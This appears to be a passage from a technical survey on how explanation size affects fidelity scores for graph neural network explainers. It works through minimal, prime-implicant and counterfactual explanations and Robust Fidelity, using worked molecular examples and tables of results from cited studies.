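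Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the GNN computes one score per class. The nitro groups add 5 to the score of *a*, an intact ring adds 2 to the score of *b*, and a fragment of the ring adds only 0.5. With two classes, the usual softmax function then gives *a* the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two scores.

| Explanation | Bonds | *P(a)*, explanation | *P(a)*, complement | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
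|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro groups (N–O bonds) | 4 | 0.993 | 0.119 | −0.041 | 0.833 |
| The same and four ring bonds | 8 | 0.989 | 0.378 | −0.036 | 0.575 |
| Whole molecule | 16 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.453 |

Moving four ring bonds from the complement to the explanation removes evidence for *b* from the complement. Because the two class probabilities sum to one, the complement's probability of *a* rises, even though no evidence for NO₂ was added. The ring bonds also bring evidence for *b* into the explanation, so Fidelity− gets slightly worse too. The whole molecule has the worst scores of the three on both measures.

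This can only happen if some features count as evidence for the rival class. If the GNN detected only NO₂ and predicted "no" whenever it was absent, including the ring would not change its output.

Lu and colleagues found that on the MUTAG molecules, the Fidelity+ of their explainer, EiG-Search, doesn't always fall as the explanations get smaller. EiG-Search maximises the fidelity difference, and as they explain, a gain in Fidelity− can outweigh a loss in Fidelity+. The result therefore isn't evidence that a rival class is responsible.

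### One explainer at several sizes

*GNNX-BENCH* varied the explanation size for several explainers by keeping the highest-scoring edges at each size, then measured how often the GNN predicted the original label from the explanation alone. This share usually rose with size. One exception was on the MUTAG dataset with PGExplainer, which trains a neural network to score edges.

*GNNX-BENCH* explains that a larger subgraph can capture less because the effect of an edge depends on which edges are already in the explanation. An explainer only approximates these joint effects, so it may add an edge that looks important by itself but makes the subgraph as a whole worse.

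The benchmark also deleted between one and ten of the highest-scoring edges and counted how many predictions changed. On all six datasets, more deletions changed more predictions. Random deletions would be expected to do the same, so the upward trend is little evidence of how well the explainers work. Fewer predictions changed on the datasets with larger graphs. An average MUTAG molecule has 20 edges, so ten edges are about half of it. IMDB-B, a dataset of actors who appeared in films together, averages 97 edges per graph, so ten are only about a tenth.

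In another test, *GNNX-BENCH* trained new GNNs only on the explanations. A new GNN can learn to use whatever is informative in the subgraphs and ignore the rest, so this test is closer to the information argument than running the original GNN on an unfamiliar fragment. In most cases, accuracy rose with the number of edges, but it seldom matched the original GNN's.

SubgraphX's results were less regular. On the Mutagenicity dataset, the new GNN's accuracy was 1.11 times the original's with one edge and 1.02 times with ten. On MUTAG, the ratio was 1.08 with four edges, 0.11 with five and 1.08 again with seven. *GNNX-BENCH* calls the SubgraphX figures unreliable because they come from a small number of graphs, and the large swings on MUTAG support this.

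In *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the explanations from their explainer, OPEN, by raising the explanation density (which they call edge density) from 0.1 to 1.0. OPEN learns a probability for each node and edge and uses these to assemble a subgraph. As density rose, Fidelity+ improved and the KL divergence tended to fall. Fidelity− was worse at low densities, and they suggest that the subgraph may then leave out features that the GNN needs.

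These trends fit the usual expectation, but part of the improvement is built in. Fidelity− and the KL divergence have to end at zero if the highest setting really returns the whole graph. (The setting and the result can differ: OPEN's default density for one dataset is 0.35, and its explanations there kept 21% of the edges.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparse explanations are easier to interpret and dense ones more accurate. They measured only accuracy. Their experiment had no readers, so the claim about interpretation is a plausible assumption.

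Verma and colleagues found a clear case in which fidelity fell as the subgraph grew. They ran SubgraphX with budgets of 6, 8, 10 and 12 edges on BA-2Motifs, where the planted motif is a ring or a house shape. Its characterization score fell with each increase, from 0.8 with 6 edges to 0.6 with 12. On MUTAG, SubgraphX's score rose with the budget.

Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to the way SubgraphX prunes the graph from the top down, with a larger budget letting it keep peripheral edges that "dilute the explanation". This is plausible for a dataset with a single small motif per graph, because once the motif is in the subgraph, everything else is background. But it is still a conjecture, because they didn't test a version of SubgraphX that could drop the peripheral edges, and the score combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, so we can't tell from the fall alone which of them got worse.

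Their own method may return fewer edges than the budget allows, and its scores rose as the budget grew. In a repeat on 20 graphs from BA-2Motifs, one version of the method averaged 0.43, 0.50, 0.92 and 0.96 at the four budgets. The averages also rose at every step on the other three datasets, and for both versions, although some of the increases were no larger than the variation between runs. The budget argument explains why a method that can stop early should suffer less from a generous budget, but it doesn't guarantee that scores will rise, because the search is approximate and maximises a mixture of fidelity and other goals.

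The jump between 8 and 10 edges is odd, because a five-node ring has five edges and a house has six, so both should fit into the smallest budget. The budget may count each edge twice, once in each direction, as graph libraries often do. The ring would then need a budget of 10 and the house one of 12.

Explainers that use exactly the permitted number of edges don't always get worse as that number rises, either. When Verma and colleagues increased the number of edges kept from 6 to 12 on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's score rose from 0.08 to 0.13 and PGExplainer's from 0.18 to 0.31. These low starting scores suggest that the first six edges probably missed most of the motif, so adding more could recover some of it. SubgraphX started at 0.8, so its score had much further to fall. This suggests that extra edges help while important ones are still missing and can do harm afterwards.

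Which explainer scores higher also depends on the edge budget. SubgraphX scored higher than Verma and colleagues' method on BA-2Motifs at 6 and 8 edges but lower at 10 and 12.

### Different explainers at different sizes

Studies often report results for each explainer at whatever subgraph size it returns. Zhang and colleagues did this for 11 explainers on Cora, a network of scientific papers whose subjects the GNN predicts. In the test below, the papers differed from those in the training data in their number of links. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are label-based, so a Fidelity− of 0.585 means that for 58.5% of the explanations, the GNN predicted a different label than it did for the whole graph.

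The table shows seven of the explainers. GradCAM uses gradients to score nodes, and ProxyExplainer is designed to generate explanations that resemble the training data. CF-GNNExplainer searches for edges whose removal changes the prediction, and KRCW searches for explanations that still hold when the rest of the graph changes.

| Explainer | Share of edges kept | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|
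| GradCAM | 0.7% | 0.585 | 0.004 |
| OPEN | 21% | 0.332 | 0.570 |
| ProxyExplainer | 23% | 0.556 | 0.250 |
| GNNExplainer | 23% | 0.140 | 0.605 |
| PGExplainer | 24% | 0.501 | 0.255 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 51% | 0.360 | 0.381 |
| KRCW | 99% | 0.039 | 0.508 |

As expected, the smallest explanations have the worst Fidelity− and the largest have the best. Between these extremes, size predicts Fidelity− poorly. CF-GNNExplainer kept more than twice as many edges as GNNExplainer, but its Fidelity− was more than twice as high. Four explainers kept between 21% and 24% of the edges, yet their Fidelity− ranged from 0.140 to 0.556, most of the range in the table.

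Fidelity+ doesn't always increase with subgraph size either. Removing GNNExplainer's explanations, which contained 23% of the edges, changed 60% of the predictions, while removing KRCW's, which contained nearly all the edges, changed only 51%. A likely reason is that a paper's words are often enough to predict its subject, so the GNN can still use them when almost all the links are gone.

The table reports each explainer at only one size, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the method. We therefore can't conclude from it that GNNExplainer would do worse if it kept 51% of the edges. The table does show that the method can matter far more than a moderate difference in size.

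KRCW's results on another dataset, a set of synthetic graphs with planted motifs, show that good fidelity scores can mean little. The fraction of edges its explanations kept was 1 to four decimal places, and its Fidelity+ of 1.00 and Fidelity− of 0.0008 were almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues list KRCW among the methods that represent "ideal performance", but returning the whole graph would give a similar Fidelity− without an explainer.

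### When almost any large subgraph will do

*From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a high score comes from size alone. Its explainer, GSPELL, passes the GNN's internal node vectors to a large language model and prompts it to identify which neighbours support the prediction. The paper compares GSPELL on Cora with several other explainers and two simple baselines: the target paper alone, and a random subgraph half the size of the neighbourhood that the GNN can use. The main score is the share of predictions that stay the same when the GNN receives only the explanation, so higher is better.

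| Explanation | Average number of nodes | Predictions repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Target paper alone | 1.0 | 77.5% |
| GSPELL | 2.1 | 86.5% |
| Language-model baseline | 3.3 | 94.5% |
| PGExplainer | 9.0 | 82.0% |
| GNNExplainer | 17.9 | 96.5% |
| Random subgraph | 18.7 | 93.7% |

GNNExplainer has the highest score, but a random subgraph of about the same size comes within three percentage points of it. Cora is homophilic, meaning linked papers tend to have the same subject, so almost any large set of neighbours leads the GNN to the same prediction as the full neighbourhood. Most of GNNExplainer's 19-point lead over the target paper alone therefore comes from how many nodes it returns rather than which ones.

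Small explanations can't rely on this effect. With about three nodes, the language-model baseline did slightly better than 19 random ones, so choosing nodes carefully can make up for much of the difference in size. GSPELL's explanations were smaller still, but they failed to reproduce about one prediction in seven. Its fidelity was ten percentage points below GNNExplainer's, a larger gap than the "marginal" one Baghershahi and colleagues describe, though two nodes are easier to inspect than 18.

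To test deletion, Baghershahi and colleagues compared removing each explanation's nodes with removing the same number of random nodes. On Cora, removing GNNExplainer's nodes lowered the GNN's accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for random nodes. For GSPELL, the drops were 5.8 and 1.2 points. They compare the ratios of these drops, which favour GSPELL by 4.8 to 2.0, but the differences favour GNNExplainer by 8.0 points to 4.6. Both comparisons are fair. The ratio measures how much better than chance the chosen nodes are, and the difference measures how much of the GNN's accuracy depends on that choice.

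On LIAR, a dataset of political statements, subgraph size made no difference. The target node alone reproduced every prediction, as did GNNExplainer's explanations, which averaged 474 nodes.

The largest explanations came from WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where GNNExplainer returned 1,931 nodes on average. Random subgraphs containing half the neighbourhood averaged 995 nodes, so GNNExplainer must have kept about 97% of the neighbourhood. Removing its nodes lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, as did removing the same number of random nodes. The two selections were almost the same because each left out only about 3% of the neighbourhood.

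## Why can a small subgraph be enough for the prediction yet leave out much that the model relies on?

A graph can contain redundant evidence for a prediction, as the neighbourhoods in Cora did. In p-dinitrobenzene, either nitro group alone is enough for an NO₂ detector to predict "yes", so removing only one changes little.

Suppose a class depends on the presence of motif A or motif B, and a graph contains both. Deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, which makes each motif look unimportant although the model uses both. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection to deletion tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), and Chaszczewicz recounts their example in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

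### What is enough, and what is everything that matters?

The idealised detector counts a nitro group only if both its nitrogen–oxygen bonds are intact. The two bonds of one group are enough for a "yes", but all four bonds in the molecule's two nitro groups matter, because either group could produce the "yes" alone. The table adds a stricter detector that requires two nitro groups.

| Bonds of p-dinitrobenzene | At least one nitro group | At least two nitro groups |
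|---|---|---|
| Fewest that are enough for "yes" | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest whose deletion gives "no" | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest that do both | 3 | 4 |
| All that matter | 4 | 4 |

For the detector that needs only one group, keeping both bonds of one group is enough to preserve the prediction, while changing it takes deleting one bond from each group. An explanation with three bonds, one complete group plus one bond from the other, meets both requirements. It gets perfect label-based scores, with a Fidelity− of 0 and a Fidelity+ of 1, but leaves out a bond that matters exactly as much as the others. Perfect scores on both measures therefore don't prove that an explanation is complete.

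The gap widens with the number of copies. In a molecule with ten nitro groups, two bonds would still be enough, but changing the prediction would take ten deletions and 20 bonds would matter. The pattern reverses for p-dinitrobenzene with the stricter detector, where a single deletion changes the prediction but all four bonds are needed to reproduce it.

### Minimal, prime-implicant and counterfactual explanations

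Let $g(G)$ be the label that the classifier gives to the whole graph $G$. Three definitions of an explanation make these differences precise.

- A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph $R$ with $g(R) = g(G)$. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call it a "trivial explanation".
- A prime-implicant explanation is a subgraph $R$ that fixes the label whatever happens to the rest of the graph, so $g(R') = g(G)$ for every $R'$ with $R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$. No smaller part of $R$ may have this property.
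- A counterfactual explanation, if one can only delete edges, is the smallest set of edges $D$ with $g(G \setminus D) \neq g(G)$.

Minimal and prime-implicant explanations differ when part of the graph is evidence against the prediction. In the earlier example with two classes, nitro groups were evidence for class *a* and the carbon ring was evidence for class *b*. Suppose each intact nitro group adds 1.5 to the score of *a*, and the ring adds 2 to the score of *b*. Broken groups add nothing, and ties go to *b*. The whole molecule scores 3 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so it is in class *a*.

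One nitro group alone also gives *a*, by 1.5 to 0, so the minimal explanation has two bonds. But if the ring is added back without the other group, *b* wins by 2 to 1.5. Only the two groups together guarantee *a* whatever the rest of the molecule contributes, so the prime-implicant explanation has four bonds. The counterfactual explanation has one bond, because breaking one bond in either group leaves *a* with 1.5 against 2 for *b*. All three explanations are correct by their own definitions.

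Prime-implicant explanations also take a lot of computation to verify. Checking a two-bond candidate in p-dinitrobenzene by brute force means running the GNN with every combination of the other 14 bonds, which is 16,384 runs. Confirming that a minimal candidate keeps the label takes one run, although proving that nothing smaller would keep it takes more. *Zorro* uses a less strict test, RDT-Fidelity, which measures how often the prediction stays the same when random values replace the features outside the explanation. *Zorro* notes that an explanation can preserve the prediction by itself and still score poorly on this test.

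### Two rules on a triangle

Azzolin and colleagues compare explanations on a triangle, three nodes with an edge between each pair, using two rules that a classifier might follow. One rule outputs "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and the other does so if every node has a neighbour. Both rules output "yes" for the triangle.

The minimal explanation is a single edge with its two endpoints, whichever rule the classifier follows. Under "every node has a neighbour", this subgraph is enough only because removing the third node leaves no node isolated. A reader can't tell from this edge which rule produced it. More examples don't help, because the two rules have identical minimal explanations on every graph where they give the same answer, as Azzolin and colleagues prove.

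Prime-implicant explanations do distinguish the rules. If the rule is that some edge must exist, one edge is enough, because adding to the subgraph can't remove it. If the rule is that every node must have a neighbour, one edge isn't enough, because the third node could be added back without its edges, leaving it isolated. Any two edges are enough, because together they reach all three nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues' example doesn't include counterfactual explanations, but they are easy to add. Suppose we can delete edges but not nodes. If the model predicts "yes" when the graph has at least one edge, changing the prediction to "no" requires deleting all three edges. If it predicts "yes" when every node has a neighbour, the change requires deleting only two edges, which isolates the node they share.

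| Explanation | "Some edge exists" | "Every node has a neighbour" | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 edge | 1 edge | Which rule applies, and that other edges would do as well |
| Prime-implicant | 1 edge | 2 edges | That other choices of edges would do as well |
| Counterfactual | 3 edges | 2 edges | How few edges would have been enough |

One prime-implicant explanation still shows only one of several alternatives. The complete set is far more informative. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the set of all prime implicants of a propositional formula is enough to reconstruct it.

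Minimal explanations work worst when the answer is "no". Suppose a graph has three nodes and only two of them are joined, so "every node has a neighbour" is false. Any of the three nodes is a valid minimal explanation, because a node taken out of the graph by itself has no neighbour, although one would expect the explanation to be the isolated node. The isolated node is the only prime-implicant explanation, because the other two have a neighbour again once their edge is restored.

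For many of the tasks researchers use to test explainers, however, the distinction disappears. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a rule only requires some pattern to be present, every minimal explanation of a "yes" is also a prime-implicant explanation, since adding edges can't remove the pattern. Not every prime-implicant explanation is minimal, though. If a detector accepted either a nitro group or a carbon ring, the six bonds of the ring would be a prime-implicant explanation for p-dinitrobenzene, while a search for the smallest subgraph would always return a nitro group.

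Azzolin and colleagues also connect these definitions to sufficiency and necessity. They measure sufficiency by perturbing the complement of the explanation, and necessity by perturbing the explanation itself, and record whether the label changes. An explanation is perfectly sufficient exactly when it contains a prime-implicant explanation, and it has some necessity only if it overlaps with every prime-implicant explanation. Under the rule "some edge exists", each edge of the triangle is a prime-implicant explanation, so an explanation with any necessity must include the whole triangle. The one-edge explanation is therefore perfectly sufficient but has a necessity of zero.

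A complete explanation can therefore be large. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the minimal explanation for "every node has a neighbour" is still one edge, but a prime-implicant explanation needs at least 500, since each edge reaches only two nodes.

### Searching for small deletions

In 2021, *CF-GNNExplainer* turned the search for a counterfactual explanation into an optimisation problem. The method gives every edge in the target node's neighbourhood an adjustable weight, squashes the weights to between 0 and 1, deletes the edges below 0.5 and runs the trained GNN on what remains. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

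$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ pushes the GNN away from its original label and drops to zero once the label has changed, and $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ counts the deleted edges. After 500 rounds, the method returns the smallest deletion it has found that changes the label. The user doesn't have to set a size in advance, which was unusual at the time.

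The experiments used three synthetic graphs with planted motifs, in which the GNN had to recognise the nodes that belong to a motif.

| Dataset and motif | Edges in motif | Labels changed | Average deletions | Deletions only inside the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles, six-node ring | 6 | 79% | 2.09 | 94% |
| Tree-Grid, 3 × 3 grid | 12 | 93% | 1.47 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes, house | 6 | 61% | 2.39 | 96% |

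Random deletions changed every label, but they removed about five edges per node on Tree-Cycles, nine on Tree-Grid and 503 on BA-Shapes. CF-GNNExplainer's deletions were far more selective. They are also much smaller than the motifs, but this doesn't lower the scores in the last column, which the paper calls accuracy. An explanation counts as correct if all its edges lie inside the motif, so a single edge of a 12-edge grid gets a perfect score. Deleting one edge is enough to break a ring, but someone who saw only that edge couldn't tell that the GNN relied on a ring.

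The deletions aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. In *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023) prove that finding the smallest label-changing edit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. They also show that deletion can't change some labels. For example, if an ideal NO₂ detector labels benzene "no", no deletion can create the nitro group needed to change that label. Their explainer, InduCE, can therefore also add edges.

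Counterfactual explainers still usually work by deleting edges, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), which combines deletion with addition. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that "supergraph-based" explanations, which contain edges missing from the input, can be useful too. The usual sparsity measure doesn't apply to them, because it is a share of the input graph and the added edges aren't in that graph.

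### Asking for sufficiency and necessity together

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a molecule that a GNN predicts to be mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group. An explainer that searches only for a sufficient subgraph returns the nitrobenzene along with parts of other rings. One that searches only for a deletion that changes the label returns three bonds. Deleting them breaks the nitrobenzene, but they are too few to identify it.

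Their method, CF², looks for a subgraph that passes both tests. Let $y$ be the original label and $y'$ its strongest rival, and let $M$ be a soft mask over the edges. Leaving out a similar mask for node features, CF² minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda\left[\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\right]$$

$$L_f = \max\left(0,\; 0.5 + P(y' \mid S) - P(y \mid S)\right)$$

$$L_c = \max\left(0,\; 0.5 + P(y \mid G \setminus S) - P(y' \mid G \setminus S)\right)$$

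The term $\|M\|_1$, the total edge weight, keeps the explanation small. $L_f$ is zero once the explanation $S$ alone gives the original label a lead of at least 0.5 in probability. $L_c$ is zero once the complement gives the rival label the same lead. The parameter $\alpha$, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6, balances the two tests. On the two datasets where they varied it, every mixture did better than either test alone.

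They tested CF² on 2,301 molecules, chosen so that all the mutagenic ones contain nitrobenzene and none of the others do. The table's last column gives the share of the nitrobenzene's edges that each method found.

| Explainer | Average edges | Explanation alone keeps the label | Deletion changes the label | Nitrobenzene found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.0 | 97.4% | 71.8% | 85% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.7 | 7.5% | 96.3% | 39% |
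| CF² | 15.0 | 100% | 97.4% | 89% |

CF-GNNExplainer's result shows most clearly that the edges necessary for a prediction may not be sufficient for it. Deleting its edges changed nearly every prediction, but keeping only those edges reproduced about one in 13. GNNExplainer had the opposite weakness, though a milder one. CF² did well on both tests without using more edges than GNNExplainer. On CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, CF² again did better than GNNExplainer on both tests, with an average of 3.2 edges against five.

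These tests somewhat favour CF² because it optimises them. Tan and colleagues therefore also compared the explanations with the known motifs on three datasets. On each dataset, ranking the four explainers by how well they matched the motifs gave the same order as ranking them by the two tests combined. This agreement is reassuring, although four explainers is a small sample.

Even so, on average, about a third of the edges CF² returned for the molecules lay outside the nitrobenzene. CF² can also leave out relevant edges. With the idealised detector for at least one nitro group, the three-bond explanation of p-dinitrobenzene already satisfies both tests, so the penalty on edge weight would discourage adding the fourth bond.

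### When the planted motif isn't what the model uses

If researchers knew which edges a model relies on, they could set the explanation's size to match. With synthetic datasets, they often match it to the planted motif instead, as Tan and colleagues did for GNNExplainer. The motif determines the label in the data, but the trained GNN may have found another way to get the label right. Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with known explanations, provided the dataset avoids several pitfalls, which Chaszczewicz summarises.

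A GNN can predict a class by default, when it detects no evidence of the other class. For example, each graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a ring or a house, so a GNN could learn to detect only houses and predict "ring" whenever it detects none. The ring would then not be the reason for a "ring" prediction, and a five-edge explanation that matched the ring perfectly would be wrong about the model.

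Another reason is redundant evidence within a motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside a house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, just as the whole house did. The house has six edges, the square four and the triangle three. An explainer that correctly returned only the triangle would therefore find only half of the edges counted as the right answer, and one required to return six edges would have to add three that the GNN didn't need.

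Faber and colleagues also warn that an explainer can score well just by returning a node's nearest neighbours, and that a poor match may be due to the GNN if it hasn't learned the task properly. They built three benchmarks to avoid these problems, and none of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found direct evidence that GNNs can bypass a planted motif. They trained three types of GNN on four synthetic datasets, and all reached 100% accuracy. But on three of the datasets, the average number of neighbours per node is enough to separate the classes. In BA-2Motifs, this average is 2 for graphs with a ring and 2.08 for graphs with a house, because a house has one more edge.

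Fontanesi and colleagues tested which rule each GNN had learned by comparing its explanations with the motif and with the well-connected nodes, those with more than three neighbours. A score of 1 means every relevant node ranks above every irrelevant one, and 0.5 is chance. On BA-2Motifs, explanations from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based explainer, scored 0.78 against the motif and 1.0 against the well-connected nodes for a recursive GNN called GESN. For another GNN, GIN, the scores were 1.0 and 0.41.

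They conclude that GESN learned to use the number of neighbours, while the other two GNNs learned the motifs. The results are less clear for one of those two, GC, because its explanations on BA-2Motifs also matched the well-connected nodes better than the motif. Either way, two GNNs with identical accuracy on the same graphs can need explanations that differ in size and location.

A close match with the motif also doesn't show that an explanation includes everything the model relies on. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a biased GNN on a dataset where the rest of the graph also indicated the label. PGExplainer still returned the motif, much as it did for an unbiased GNN, so a benchmark that scores explanations by whether they find the motif would have counted this as a success.

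Real data have the same problem. Tan and colleagues treat nitrobenzene as the one discriminative motif in the full dataset of 4,337 molecules, but only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules contain it. For the other 81%, the size of a nitrobenzene is no guide to how large the explanation should be. Some models don't rely on a motif at all. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) built a GNN out of readable decision trees and found that it classified proteins by counting certain chemical structures, without regard to how the amino acids were connected. It predicted an enzyme if the count stayed below a limit, which no small subgraph can show.

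### Are minimal explanations good enough?

A minimal explanation is easy to read and check, since anyone with the model can run it on the subgraph and see whether the label stays the same. If the model detects a single motif, the graph contains one copy of it, and the model needs every edge of that copy, then the minimal explanation also contains everything the model relies on. Even when a molecule contains several nitro groups, an explanation showing one of them may satisfy a chemist who only wants to know whether the prediction had a sensible basis.

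The argument against minimal explanations is that most people need more than a subgraph that is enough for the prediction. A chemist who wants p-dinitrobenzene to pass a toxicity filter, and who replaces the one nitro group in the explanation, will find that the prediction hasn't changed. An auditor has a worse problem. If a model can reach the same decision through either a legitimate pattern or one it shouldn't use, and the legitimate pattern has fewer edges, the minimal explanation will show only the legitimate pattern.

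Self-explaining GNNs select a subgraph and then classify the graph from that subgraph alone. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model with perfect accuracy, several common training objectives for these models reward exactly the minimal explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selected subgraphs can be "unambiguously unrelated" to how such models infer labels.

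A repeated search could reveal redundancy while keeping each minimal explanation short. It would find a minimal explanation, delete it, and search again until the label changes. On p-dinitrobenzene, this returns one nitro group and then the other, then stops with all four bonds found. It works less well when the alternatives overlap. On the triangle, under "every node has a neighbour", any two edges form a prime-implicant explanation. Deleting two edges already changes the answer, so the search would end without showing that the third edge could have replaced either of them.

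## Can fidelity scores at different sizes be trusted?

Measuring Fidelity− means running the GNN on the explanation subgraph alone, and measuring Fidelity+ means running it on the graph without that subgraph. The GNN usually wasn't trained on either kind of input, so its prediction may change because important edges are missing or just because the input is out of distribution.

How unusual the input is depends on the explanation's size. With a two-bond explanation of p-dinitrobenzene, the fragment lacks 14 of the 16 bonds and the complement lacks two. With a 12-bond explanation, the fragment lacks four and the complement lacks 12. A fidelity–sparsity curve therefore reflects both the explanation's quality and the GNN's response to missing bonds. Combining the two scores doesn't solve this, because the fragment and the complement lack 16 bonds between them, so one always lacks at least eight.

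### Deleting edges that don't matter

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested how much this matters on BA-HouseGrid, a set of synthetic graphs that each contain either a house or a grid motif. They deleted edges in three orders: motif first, motif last and random. The GNN's accuracy fell even when they had deleted only edges outside the motif, which carry no information about the label. An explainer could therefore get a high Fidelity+ for selecting those edges.

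They then fine-tuned the GNN (trained it a little further) on the damaged graphs at each size. Motif-last deletions no longer lowered accuracy, but motif-first deletions lowered it sharply once 10% of the edges were gone. The contrast was similar on MUTAG.

Fidelity scores can also be misleading when only the explanation is kept. Amara and colleagues ranked explainers by how well the prediction survives on the explanation alone. Random edge scores came first on BA-2Motifs, and a ranking that puts the correct explanation last came first on graphs made from handwritten digits.

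In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) compare a correct and a wrong explanation for one molecule from MUTAG. The correct explanation had a Fidelity+ of 0.619 and a Fidelity− of 0.627, for a fidelity difference of −0.008. The wrong explanation, chosen to contain no information about the label, had a Fidelity+ of 0.697 and a Fidelity− of −0.030, for a difference of 0.727.

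### What fidelity is supposed to approximate

Zheng and colleagues define what a good explanation would be if one could measure it directly. Let $\Psi(G)$ be the explanation subgraph that an explainer $\Psi$ returns for the graph $G$, and $\hat{Y}$ the GNN's predicted label. A classifier is $(s, \zeta)$-explainable if some explainer satisfies both

$$I(\hat{Y};\, G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}) \le \zeta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \le s$$

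The first condition limits the information lost. Once someone knows that the graph contains the explanation, the rest of the graph can add at most $\zeta$ of information about the prediction. The second condition limits the average number of edges to $s$, although individual explanations may be larger. A GNN that gives every graph the same label meets both conditions with empty explanations, because the graph provides no information about a prediction that never changes.

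This is a definition of sufficiency, so one nitro group of p-dinitrobenzene would satisfy it. It doesn't specify which combination of $s$ and $\zeta$ to prefer.

Calculating the information term would require the probabilities of all possible graphs, so researchers use fidelity as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues call a substitute "well-behaved" if it ranks explainers in the same order as the information term. They prove that the fidelity difference is well-behaved in a narrow case, where a single fixed motif decides the label and the classifier detects it perfectly in any graph, including fragments.

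They also construct a case where it fails. Suppose random graphs have 100 nodes, each possible edge exists with probability 0.1, and some graphs also contain a particular ring through all the nodes. (The numbers are illustrative.) The classifier outputs "yes" if the ring is present and the graph has at least 250 edges. Almost every graph has far more than 250 edges, so in practice the output depends only on whether the ring is present.

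The ring's 100 edges are therefore the right explanation. But the classifier outputs "no" both for the ring alone, because 100 edges are too few, and for the graph without the ring, so Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are both 1 and the fidelity difference is 0. Adding 150 irrelevant edges to the explanation lowers Fidelity− to 0 and raises the fidelity difference to 1. On a curve of fidelity difference against explanation size, this jump would look like the point where the explanation became complete.

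### Robust Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' solution, Robust Fidelity, is to damage the graph only slightly:

1. For Robust Fidelity+, delete a random share $\alpha^+$ of the explanation's edges from the full graph and measure how far the prediction falls.
2. For Robust Fidelity−, keep the whole explanation, delete a random share $\alpha^-$ of the complement's edges, and again measure the fall.
3. Repeat each step with new random draws, 50 times by default, and average the results.

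If $D_\alpha(\cdot)$ picks each edge of a subgraph for deletion with probability $\alpha$, then

$$\text{RFid}^+ = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G \setminus D_{\alpha^+}(S))\right]$$

$$\text{RFid}^- = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G \setminus D_{\alpha^-}(G \setminus S))\right]$$

Setting both shares to 1 gives the ordinary scores. Setting both to 0 leaves the graph undamaged, but then every explanation scores zero. The main experiments set both to 0.1. (The 2023 paper states its second parameter as the share of the complement kept, 0.9.)

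The idealised NO₂ detector's "yes" for p-dinitrobenzene flips only if both nitro groups break. With the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds as the explanation, each group breaks with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so Robust Fidelity+ is 0.19² = 0.036. With the three-bond explanation, which leaves out one relevant bond, it falls to 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019, whereas ordinary label-based scores rate both explanations as perfect. The signal is weak, though, with a 16% chance that none of the 50 draws for the four-bond explanation breaks both groups, so the score needs averaging over many molecules.

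Returning the whole molecule also gives a Robust Fidelity+ of 0.036, and Robust Fidelity− is 0 either way, so the score can't penalise the 12 unnecessary bonds. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity is inherently biased towards large explanations and that their version doesn't remove this bias.

To test their scores, they used datasets with known motifs and made the correct explanations worse. They removed between 0% and 90% of the motif's edges, added between 0% and 90% of the other edges, and drew ten explanations for each combination. The correct ranking was by edit distance, the number of edge changes needed to get back to the motif. The table shows how well each score's ranking agrees with it (Spearman correlation). The ideal is −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−. GCN and GIN are two common types of GNN.

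| GNN and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
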